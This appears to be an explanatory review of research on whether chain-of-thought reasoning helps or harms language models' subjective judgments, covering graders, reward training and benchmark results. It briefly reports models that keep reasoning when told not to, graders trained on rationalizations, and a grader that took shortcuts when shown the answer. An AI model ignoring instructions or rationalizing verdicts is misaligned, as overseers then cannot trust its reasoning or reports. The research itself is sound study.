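# When step-by-step reasoning fails to help, or harms, a language model's subjective judgments

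## What step-by-step reasoning is and what makes a judgment subjective

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Given a question, it can reply at once with a *direct answer*, or it can first write out its working, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Chains of thought raise accuracy on arithmetic, logic and other problems with checkable answers, and many developers now train their models to write long ones by default.

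People also ask these models for judgments, such as whether a post is hateful, what the writer of a message feels, or which of two essays is better. Much of this judging happens in AI development, where a *grader* (also called "LLM-as-a-judge") scores or compares the outputs of other models. Some studies find that written reasoning improves these judgments, and others find that it makes them worse. These findings conflict partly because researchers use "reasoning" and "subjective" loosely.

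### Why writing more gives a model more computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they generate a reply. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers, and uses the top layer's list for the last token to pick one new token. It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the reply is complete.

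When a language model answers in one word, the first token it writes is already the verdict, so it has only one pass through its layers to settle the question, however hard the question is. With a chain of thought, every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. This matters because information within a pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written text is the only route by which a result from a late layer can reach an early one, and they compare it to working memory. In a model with 40 layers, a single token allows at most 40 layer-steps in sequence, while a hundred tokens of reasoning followed by an answer allow about 4,000.

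*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a formal version of this. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, and such circuits do nearly all their work in parallel. If it can write T intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. The extra tokens help with problems made of many steps that depend on one another. The theorem is no reason to think that recognizing sarcasm in a sentence is a problem of that kind.

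Extra tokens also help by giving the model more room for parallel computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) replaced the chain of thought with meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, and on certain tasks the filler worked as well as real reasoning, although it cannot supply the serial steps. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found a smaller effect in a commercial model. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition problems right when told to answer immediately. It got 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and 300 words of placeholder Latin worked equally well. So when a model does better with a long reply than a short one, the reasoning in the reply may not be the cause.

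Unlike a row of dots, a chain of thought has content, which becomes part of the input to the answer. A chain's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it shows what determined the answer. *Rationalization* is giving reasons for a verdict that something other than those reasons produced.

### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

The older way to get a chain of thought is to ask for one, with an instruction such as "think step by step". Newer *reasoning models* are trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

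In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the model's final answer by a rule, and the model trains on the result (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model, the program matches the answer against a key or runs the code. No such program exists for whether a joke is funny. The older alternative, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that people prefer. The reward comes from a *reward model*, a model of human preferences learned from people's choices (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023).

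Korbak and colleagues note that a prompted chain of thought comes under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes. In a reasoning model, by contrast, training mostly does not score the chain directly and shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded final answer. Trained chains can also run very long. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged about 4,400 tokens per problem on a standard mathematics test with its reasoning on. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks, and then falls. Reasoning past that peak is called *overthinking*.

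A result from a model prompted to write two sentences of reasoning may therefore not hold for a model that learned, through training on mathematics, to write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Three kinds of judgment

A *tacit judgment* has a right answer but rests on cues that the judge cannot easily put into words. An everyday example is recognizing whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers also study tacit judgment with artificial grammar tasks, in which people see sequences that follow hidden rules and then decide whether new sequences fit. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) traces this line of work to Reber, who showed in 1967 that people pick up such patterns unconsciously. People generally do well at the task but are less accurate when they have to verbalize their reasoning, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large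 Language Models* (2026). Tacit judgments are not subjective, but they come up in the same debate because taste and emotion also involve criteria that people struggle to spell out.

A *subjective judgment* is one on which competent people can differ, so the standard is what people think rather than a proof or a measurement. Much of the research on language models handles this by asking several people to label each item and treating the most common label as correct. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets of this type, one of social-media posts that raters labeled as hate speech or not, and one of posts they labeled for emotion. On such data, "worse" usually means lower agreement with the majority.

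Plain accuracy is a poor measure of that agreement when one label is rare, and many papers report *macro-F1* instead. For each label, an F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of items deserving the label that received it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 10 posts in 100 are hateful and a model marks every post as harmless. Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.47 because its F1 score for the hateful label is zero.

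A different panel of raters could produce a different majority label, though, and so a different "correct" answer. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement about hate speech often follows the raters' social and cultural backgrounds.

The convention does not work at all for judgments of taste or value. If six readers in ten prefer one poem, the other four have not made a mistake. A model can still misreport how readers divide. If it puts a 60 to 40 split at 95 to 5, it gets full marks for agreeing with the majority even though it greatly understates the disagreement. A model's judgments of taste can be worse in this sense, and researchers have separate measures for it. Ni and colleagues include a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, which are similar to judgments of taste but not quite the same, because the raters shared a criterion, helpfulness, and still disagreed.

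The same data can fall into more than one category. A hate-speech dataset, for example, has both majority labels and a distribution of annotators' opinions, and a change that brings a model closer to the majority labels can take it further from the distribution. The claim that reasoning hurts subjective judgment is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of the two was measured.

### Three ways to measure the effect of reasoning

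The simplest design sends two prompts to the same model. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave ChatGPT models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and blocked reasoning by asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. The main advantage of this design is that the model's weights stay the same. However, the prompts differ in wording, and an instruction to be brief may change more than the amount of reasoning. The model may also ignore the instruction.

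A direct-answer prompt can also understate what a model can do. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adjusted a model's internal state once, just before it began to reply. Over 25 tasks, the mean accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B on the direct prompt rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with a chain of thought. They built each adjustment from internal states already sorted by whether they led to the right answer, so the method requires an answer key. Still, the result suggests that a direct answer can fail because of a poor starting state as well as a lack of written steps.

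The on/off design uses a hybrid model, which has a switch for its thinking mode. The comparison is less clean than it looks, because in Qwen3 the developers trained the "off" behaviour separately. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding it to a model that could already reason. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block, and the model has learned to respond directly after one. The design therefore compares two trained styles of reply, and these overlap. Wang and colleagues had another model inspect the thinking-off replies of three Qwen3 models on mathematics and science tests, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them.

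They also trained two models from the same starting point, a hybrid and a model that saw only direct answers. On the mathematics test, the hybrid with thinking off wrote about 2,970 tokens per problem and got 77% right, while the other model wrote 430 tokens and got 53% right. Later training can make the two modes even less distinct. When Zhu and colleagues ran RLVR on Qwen3-8B with thinking off, its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens as accuracy rose. Most of the gain disappeared when they restored the original values of the small part of the model's internal activity that separates the two modes.

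The remaining design compares a reasoning model with a separate non-reasoning model. Ni and colleagues paired models that share a base model, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This removes some differences, but everything the developers did afterwards still varies along with the reasoning. Labels such as "the RLVR model" and "the RLHF model" also oversimplify. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a further round of reinforcement learning, after the reasoning stage, to align the model with human preferences, so R1 has had both kinds of training.

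The choice of comparison can reverse a study's result. Ni and colleagues used both the two-prompt and the two-model comparison on the same data. Asking ordinary models for a chain of thought improved their estimates of how raters would split, but replacing them with reasoning models made the estimates worse.

### Models that go on reasoning when told not to

All three designs need a condition in which the model does not reason. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested how often that condition holds in six models, namely DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. The questions came from two yes/no benchmarks, two multiple-choice benchmarks and two open-ended mathematics benchmarks. Each model ran under several settings, including thinking on, thinking off, and thinking off with the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

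They then separated each reply into the final answer and any text before it. They gave GPT-5.5 only the question and that earlier text to classify whether the text contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies in the same way and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of them on average, so the rates below are probably not an artefact of using GPT-5.5 as the judge.

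| Answer format | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | Thinking off and told to give no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

These figures pool models that differ a good deal, and about three quarters of the replies come from two of the Qwen3 models. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-4B still reasoned in 98% of its open-ended replies. GPT-5.4 almost always followed the instruction, and its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark and 29 on the other. Gemini's lowest setting was "minimal", which does not turn reasoning off.

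The answer format itself affects how often a model reasons step by step. Lei and colleagues wrote one set of numerical questions in yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended versions and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 37% of replies to the yes/no version, 87% for multiple choice and 90% for the open-ended version.

None of the six benchmarks tests subjective judgment, so applying these rates to hate speech or essay quality is an extrapolation. The format result is still a useful guide. When a model must answer with a single label, such as hateful or not, and no explanation, the no-reasoning baseline probably contains little reasoning. But if a study turns thinking off and lets the model write an open-ended assessment, the model may well reason in its answer, so both conditions would include reasoning.

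Leaks of this kind make the two conditions more alike, which tends to shrink the measured effect whether reasoning helps or harms. This most undermines reports of "no difference", while a study that finds harm despite a leaky baseline has probably understated it. On tasks that need intermediate steps, strict suppression risks making reasoning look better by comparison because it lowers the baseline, as it did for GPT-5.4. Researchers can check for leaks by counting how many baseline replies contain an inference, but the count covers only visible text, and Greenblatt's filler experiment shows that a model can do extra work on a question without writing any of it down.

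## The view that a model should reason before it judges

Many people who build graders think a model should write out its reasons before giving its verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *J1*, which presents a method for training graders at Meta, that "better judgments can be made by learning how to reason". They meant this to apply to people as well as machines.

### Why judging might need steps

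This view rests on the idea that a judgment has parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RM-R1* that someone who compares two replies has to infer which criteria matter, weigh them against each other and imagine what each reply would lead to. A model that writes down the criteria first can check each reply against them one at a time, instead of judging everything in a single pass. Reasoning first should help here as it does in mathematics, provided that judging also consists of steps that build on one another.

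Supporters of this view also argue that people can check written reasons. The older kind of reward model, called *scalar*, reads a reply and outputs a number with no explanation. A *generative* reward model writes a critique that ends in a verdict or score, so a reader can see where the model went wrong.

Written reasoning can let a reader spot a weak objection that a score alone would not reveal. An example from Chen and colleagues shows this, though perhaps not as they intended. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and two chatbots reply. Their grader, RM-R1, draws up four weighted criteria, with accuracy at 40%, and marks one chatbot down for listing untypical symptoms, including vision loss. It picks the other chatbot, which matches the label. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and some patients do lose their sight, so the objection is weak.

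### How a reasoning grader learns

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two replies and a label for the better one. Most methods begin with a warm-up that teaches the model what a critique looks like. Chen and colleagues asked stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, to explain why the preferred reply was better, and then trained their own grader to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations. Because the stronger models were given the verdict before they wrote the reasons, the grader learned its style of reasoning from rationalizations.

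Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, warmed up their grader, DeepSeek-GRM, on critiques sampled from existing models. They discarded critiques that led to the wrong verdict and pairs that the model always got right. For some samples they put the right answer in the prompt, and noticed that the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. J1 starts from an ordinary Llama model without a warm-up.

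Reinforcement learning follows. For each pair the model writes a full judgment, and the three methods differ in what they ask for:

- RM-R1 first decides whether the prompt is a reasoning task or a chat task. On a reasoning task it solves the problem itself and compares the replies with its own solution. On a chat task it writes weighted criteria, justifies them, and then compares the replies.
- DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to the prompt, criticizes each reply in their light, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.
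- J1 gets a looser instruction to think before its verdict. During training it settled into listing criteria, drafting a reference answer and rechecking the replies, in about 500 tokens.

A simple rule then scores the judgment. RM-R1 receives +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. DeepSeek-GRM receives +1 if it gave the labelled reply the highest score. J1 receives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and in one version it receives the 1 only if it also picks the same reply when the two appear in the opposite order. This counters *position bias*, the tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second.

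All three methods use an algorithm that compares several attempts at judging the same pair. J1 makes five attempts. If three are right, the average reward is 0.6, so the right attempts score 0.4 above average and the wrong ones 0.6 below. Training reinforces everything in each above-average attempt, including the critique. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique full of errors gets the same reward as a careful one if both reach the right verdict.

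The labels also don't have to come from people. J1 learned from 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 of them based on real user prompts with no single right answer. To make the worse reply, a model altered the prompt and answered the altered version. This provides a label even for a subjective prompt, but the label records which reply addressed the right request, not anyone's taste.

### Gains on checkable answers and on human votes

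Chen and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this view among these papers. They trained one 32-billion-parameter model to give the verdict directly and another, on the same data, to reason first. The model that reasoned first averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the other. Most of the gain came from RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scores were 73.0% and 65.9%. On RewardBench, a mixture of chat, safety and reasoning, the gain was half a point.

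The RMB result is good evidence that reasoning can help outside mathematics. However, the reasoning model's warm-up explanations came from much stronger models, and the effect of that extra help is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning.

RM-R1's results also vary by domain. On RewardBench, the finished grader was more accurate than the original model on reasoning (95.2%, up from 86.3%), difficult chat (83.1%, up from 74.3%) and safety (91.9%, up from 86.8%). Accuracy on ordinary chat, where there was little room to improve, fell from 95.8% to 95.3%. On RM-Bench, which leans more on reasoning, the best RM-R1 model reached 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%.

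The PPE benchmark separates human preference from correctness more sharply. Half of it consists of pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. The other half consists of replies to questions with checkable answers.

| Grader | Compared with | Agreement with human votes | Picking the correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | Same model before training | 56.4% → 60.3% | 54.7% → 59.2% |
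| J1, 70B | Same model before training | 65.9% → 66.3% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Scalar model, compatible data | 68.3% → 64.7% | 66.7% → 59.8% |

The larger J1 model gained 7.2 points on checkable answers and almost nothing on human votes. This may partly be because votes are noisy, which limits how well any grader can do. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, reached only 68.0% on votes. The smaller J1 model gained on votes, but it started much lower. Both J1 rows compare a model before and after training, so they cannot isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

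J1 looks better on RewardBench, where the 70B model went from 77.4% to 90.1% on difficult chat and from 77.6% to 91.9% on safety. The chat gain may come partly from the training data. Many of the difficult chat pairs contain a sound reply and a polished one that answers a slightly different request, and J1 trained on thousands of similar pairs.

DeepSeek-GRM gives the view only mixed support. A scalar model with the same base and compatible training data, which wrote no reasons, beat it on both halves of PPE. DeepSeek-GRM still scored higher overall, 69.9% to 68.6%, because it did better on RewardBench and RMB. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the replies, while a generative model must reason well enough to find the faults explicitly. Sampling 32 judgments and using another model to choose which to count raised DeepSeek-GRM's overall score to 72.8%,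 but it still trailed the scalar model on both halves of PPE.

Their experiments also show that the criteria have to be good. GPT-4o judged difficult chat slightly worse with principles it had written itself (75.9%) than with none (76.1%). When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, it reached 77.8%. Because that filter used the answer key, the result shows that good criteria can help, but not that a model can find them unaided.

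### Evidence from models that think before they answer

A related claim is that thinking improves a model's own replies to open-ended requests. Wu and colleagues made an early case for it in *Thinking LLMs* (2024). They had a small Llama model write several private thoughts, each followed by a reply, and a grader scored only the replies. They then trained the model to favour the thoughts that had led to better replies. It eventually beat a version trained to reply directly, including on topics such as marketing and health. Before this training, telling the model to think had made its replies worse.

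Bhaskar, Ye and Chen found a similar result with newer methods in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). Models that learned to write long chains of thought, with a reward model rating their replies, scored 3 to 7 points higher on three chat benchmarks than models trained in the usual way, and 1 to 3 points higher on creative writing and general knowledge.

Both results support the idea that reasoning is useful outside mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that it helps with judging. A model writing a reply can use a plan to improve it, whereas a grader evaluates a reply that is already finished. The chat benchmarks also rely on automated graders, so they partly measure whether thinking produces text that another model rates highly.

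### Whether explaining makes a grader more consistent

Researchers can measure a model's consistency without human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen models compared every pair of answers twice, the second time in the opposite order. A model that picks the answer shown first both times has contradicted itself, and the share of such conflicts is its *instability*. A second measure counts how many verdicts would have to change to form a coherent ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, has no coherent ranking.

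In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, the graders explained their verdicts before giving them. The researchers then repeated the experiment, telling the graders to give only the verdict. On easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, instability rose for 10 of the 13 graders. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.221 to 0.364. On hard pairs, where one model had written all six answers, instability rose for only 7 graders. Qwen3-30B's rose from 0.413 to 0.649, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349.

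Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need to explain their judgments, but that some of the strongest can judge hard pairs without explanations. Their results only loosely support this. Without explanations, GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent graders on hard pairs, also improved, and GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent grader, contradicted itself a little less often but gave a less coherent ranking. Some of the graders, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, so they may still have reasoned when told to leave out the explanation.

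Feng and colleagues also tested the claim about criteria more directly by having a grader write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Instability fell by 16.1%, which suggests that graders otherwise shift their standards from pair to pair. But when several copies of Qwen3-4B debated each verdict, instability on easy pairs rose from 0.129 to 0.334.

None of this shows that explaining its judgments brings a grader closer to what people think. A grader that always picks the longer answer would never contradict itself and would produce a coherent ranking. Feng and colleagues reply that more consistent graders are also more accurate. Across their 13 models, graders with lower instability did make fewer errors on a labelled benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that result compares different models, and a single model could become more consistent by explaining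 itself while still applying the wrong standard.

People are inconsistent on these pairs too. When Feng and colleagues showed the two orders to different annotators, the annotators' verdicts conflicted on 33% of hard pairs. Some of that conflict is surely carelessness, but some is probably real disagreement, and when people disagree, a grader does not match their judgments better just by being consistent.

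### Whether better reasons give better verdicts

Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness when there are two options, because a grader with worthless reasons will still be right about half the time. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by rewarding the reasons as well. They used 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human-written critiques. They used those critiques to train one helper model to list the key points a good critique of a given pair should contain, and another to check whether the grader's critique got each point right, left it out or got it wrong.

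The score for a critique is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m is the number of points it got right, u the number it left out and e the number it got wrong. A critique with three points right, one left out and one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a bonus proportional to this score for a right one, so good reasons can never make up for a wrong verdict. If every attempt at a pair fails, the grader revises one of them using the list of points. After training, the grader works without the helpers.

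A grader built on Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for one rewarded only for its verdicts. With Gemma3-12B, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. Scores improved on both writing-quality benchmarks, and for Qwen3-4B those gains were larger than the gain on RM-Bench.

So training for better reasons did go with better verdicts. Li and colleagues' tests of the separate components, on Gemma3-12B, suggest that the link is real but that better critiques do not always bring better verdicts. Without the bonus for good critiques, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable reasons rose from 17% to 26%, and average accuracy fell by about two points. When they kept the bonus but stopped updating the model that lists the key points, that share was somewhat lower, at 23%, yet accuracy fell further, by more than three and a half points.

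Li and colleagues show that good reasons work better than poor ones. Because every grader in the controlled comparison wrote a critique, the study does not show whether writing good reasons is better than writing none.

### What the view predicts where no answer can be checked

Li and colleagues expect written critiques to be "particularly valuable in non-verifiable domains" such as creative writing, because judging such work requires a sense of nuance. If so, a model that reasons first should agree with people more often than the same model answering directly, even on tasks with no answer key. The advantage should be largest where people can say what they are looking for, as with the helpfulness of a reply. It should also grow as the model is given more room to reason. Chen and colleagues found this trend when they raised the token limit from 512 to 8,192, although their average mixed checkable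 tasks with subjective ones.

The view gives no reason to expect reasoning itself to cause harm. If a model judges worse after writing out its reasons, defenders of the view can answer that the reasons were bad, and the results on poor principles and unreliable critiques give that answer some support. But the same answer could excuse any failure unless they show that the critiques were poor by some measure other than the verdicts they led to.

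## The view that reasoning pays mainly on mathematics and logic

On the PPE benchmark, the larger J1 grader improved mainly on questions with checkable answers. A year before J1, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported a similar split across a much wider range of tasks in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They argue that a chain of thought helps substantially only on mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. On other tasks, a direct answer is about as accurate and takes much less compute.

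### What 110 papers found

Sprague and colleagues began with the 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answers from the same model on the same dataset. Those papers provided 1,218 comparisons over 264 datasets. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They excluded methods that query a model repeatedly and models specially trained in chain of thought. They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories based on the descriptions, not the results.

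Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference in favor of reasoning, because reasoning uses more computation. A model that answered directly several times and pooled its answers might have gained as much.

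One of these other categories was text classification, which covers sentiment, misinformation and hate speech, so it includes many of the judgments that researchers score against majority labels. But the 0.7-point gain is an average that also covers translation, reading comprehension and expert knowledge, so we can infer little from it about text classification alone.

The evidence on judging writing is even thinner. Tianwen Li and colleagues found no improvement from reasoning when models assessed young students' revisions, and Stahl and colleagues found none when models scored essays. Jia and colleagues found a large improvement when models rated the quality of dialogues, but their data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check why.

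### Fourteen models and an equals sign

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, prompting for direct answers and for step-by-step reasoning. They checked that the models answered directly when prompted to, and nearly all of those answers began within the first 60 characters of the reply. The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning, in percent. They use "soft reasoning" to mean questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries.

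| Category | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 → 50.2 | 36.5 → 63.3 | 15.9 → 53.5 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 68.3 | 43.8 → 52.3 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 → 77.5 | 82.9 → 88.6 | 65.2 → 71.3 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 74.0 | 54.4 → 49.4 |
| Common sense | 74.8 → 75.7 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 64.0 → 66.1 |

The gain on knowledge questions came largely from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from elementary mathematics to medical genetics, and its harder version, MMLU Pro. An equals sign in either the question or the model's reply was the best predictor Sprague and colleagues found of whether reasoning would help.

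"To CoT or not to CoT? Chain-of-thought helps mainly on math and ..." reports that as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU came from questions involving an equals sign. The share was about that high for Llama 3.1 70B, but it was 10% for Llama 2 7B, 58% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the median was about 62%. The result is still striking because only about a tenth of the questions involved an equals sign. GPT-4o's figures work out to a gain of about 23 points on those questions and 2 points on the rest.

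### Planning a solution and executing it

Sprague and colleagues explain this by dividing problem solving into *planning* and *execution*. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, and execution carries it out. In one of their examples, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

They had models write out a plan, as a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for logic. The model then either answered at once or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, an external program ran the plan. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

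| Method | School arithmetic | Same, larger numbers | Simple deduction | Harder logic (FOLIO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then answer at once | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then work step by step | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then external program | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

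In arithmetic, writing a plan without the working added only three points. The plan also gives the model extra tokens to compute with, so extra computation alone cannot explain the large gain from reasoning. The external program did even better than reasoning when the numbers were large, and Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs.

The explanation fits logic less well. On FOLIO no method made much difference, partly because the external program could not run about one plan in six. On the simple deductions, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got most of its improvement from the plan alone. It scored 23% when answering directly, 56% with the plan, and 73% with an ordinary chain of thought. But guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%, so its direct answers probably had some problem other than a lack of reasoning.

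### Why judgments offer little to execute

Sprague and colleagues call a problem *symbolic* if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 fits into arithmetic. Their example of a non-symbolic question is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could force it into formal logic, but there is no standard way to do so.

Some problems combine a formal rule with informal judgment. In the murder mysteries, the murderer is the person with a motive, the means and an opportunity, but deciding whether a character had a motive takes common sense. Similarly, a rule for hate speech could classify a post as hateful if it targets a protected group and expresses contempt. Applying that rule is trivial once a model has judged whether the post expresses contempt, but that judgment is hard, and on this account written steps do little to help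 with it.

The account may be too narrow even for factual questions. StrategyQA asks things like whether Aristotle used a laptop, which takes two facts and almost no computation, yet step-by-step reasoning significantly improved the results of ten of the 14 models. Sprague and colleagues explain this by noting that StrategyQA was designed to reward breaking a question into steps. But this also means that breaking up a question can help even when each step is easy, and some subjective judgments may also break into easy steps.

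### The case of the moral scenarios

One apparent exception in the 110 papers is a large gain from reasoning on "moral scenarios", a set of MMLU questions, which looks like evidence that reasoning improves moral judgment. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) gives an example question with two scenarios. The narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one and in the suburbs in the other. The model has to choose which is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards as of 2020, from four options: both, only the first, only the second, or neither.

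Sprague and colleagues point out that each item combines two independent questions. Neither is hard in this example, but a model that answers directly must judge both and find the matching option in a single pass. With a chain of thought, it can judge the scenarios one at a time and then find the option. Reasoning would then help the model keep track of its judgments and match them to an option, without changing the moral judgments themselves.

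This is plausible, but they infer it from the format of the questions. A direct test would be to ask about each scenario separately and see whether the gain disappears. The gain is also unreliable. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did worse on these questions when told to reason step by step than when it answered directly.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average gain on soft reasoning was 2 points, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 8, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5. The average seems to be small because reasoning helped some models and harmed others, not because it made no difference.

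Results vary more across models on BiGGen Bench, a soft-reasoning dataset in which a grader scores free-form replies. Sprague and colleagues asked the models to plan each reply before writing it. Across the 14 models, the share of replies with a good score rose by less than a point on average. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12 points, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nearly 12, and Qwen 2 7B lost 24.

Social IQa, which tests common sense about social interactions, is the dataset closest to everyday judgments about people. Reasoning lowered the scores of 9 of the 14 models, with an average change of −1.3 points. The two Gemini models lost the most, at 4 to 5 points each. More than half of each of these losses could be an artefact, because the software that extracts answers failed on about 4% of the two models' reasoned replies and almost none of their direct ones. The results are therefore weak evidence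 of harm, and they show no sign of a benefit.

### Whether the pattern holds for reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier that reasoned because they were prompted to. Sprague and colleagues called for models with more training in reasoning, and developers have since built many.

Such models still gain a great deal from reasoning on formal problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles about what is in front of or behind what, and going from no reasoning to low effort raised its accuracy by 20.6 points. But a formal task can be too easy to benefit. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on character-level tasks it already did nearly perfectly.

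Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, ran a broader comparison of 33 models. Turning thinking on raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 97.4% to 99.3% on simple questions, most of them from 72 subject areas, and from 32.1% to 58.3% on hard logic, algorithm and mathematics problems. These results fit the same pattern, in large part because of how the questions were chosen. They kept a simple general question only if another model answered it correctly all eight times, which left little room for improvement. They kept a type of reasoning puzzle only if a small model with thinking on beat a much larger one with thinking off by more than 10 points.

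In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test. They had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning on and off, then trained smaller models on one set of answers or the other. At 14 billion parameters, the models trained on reasoning scored 21 points higher on open-ended mathematics and 15 points higher on multiple-choice mathematics. They also scored 8 points higher on general tasks, such as reading comprehension and common sense, in both formats. At the smallest size, the models trained on reasoning scored 6 points lower on general multiple-choice questions.

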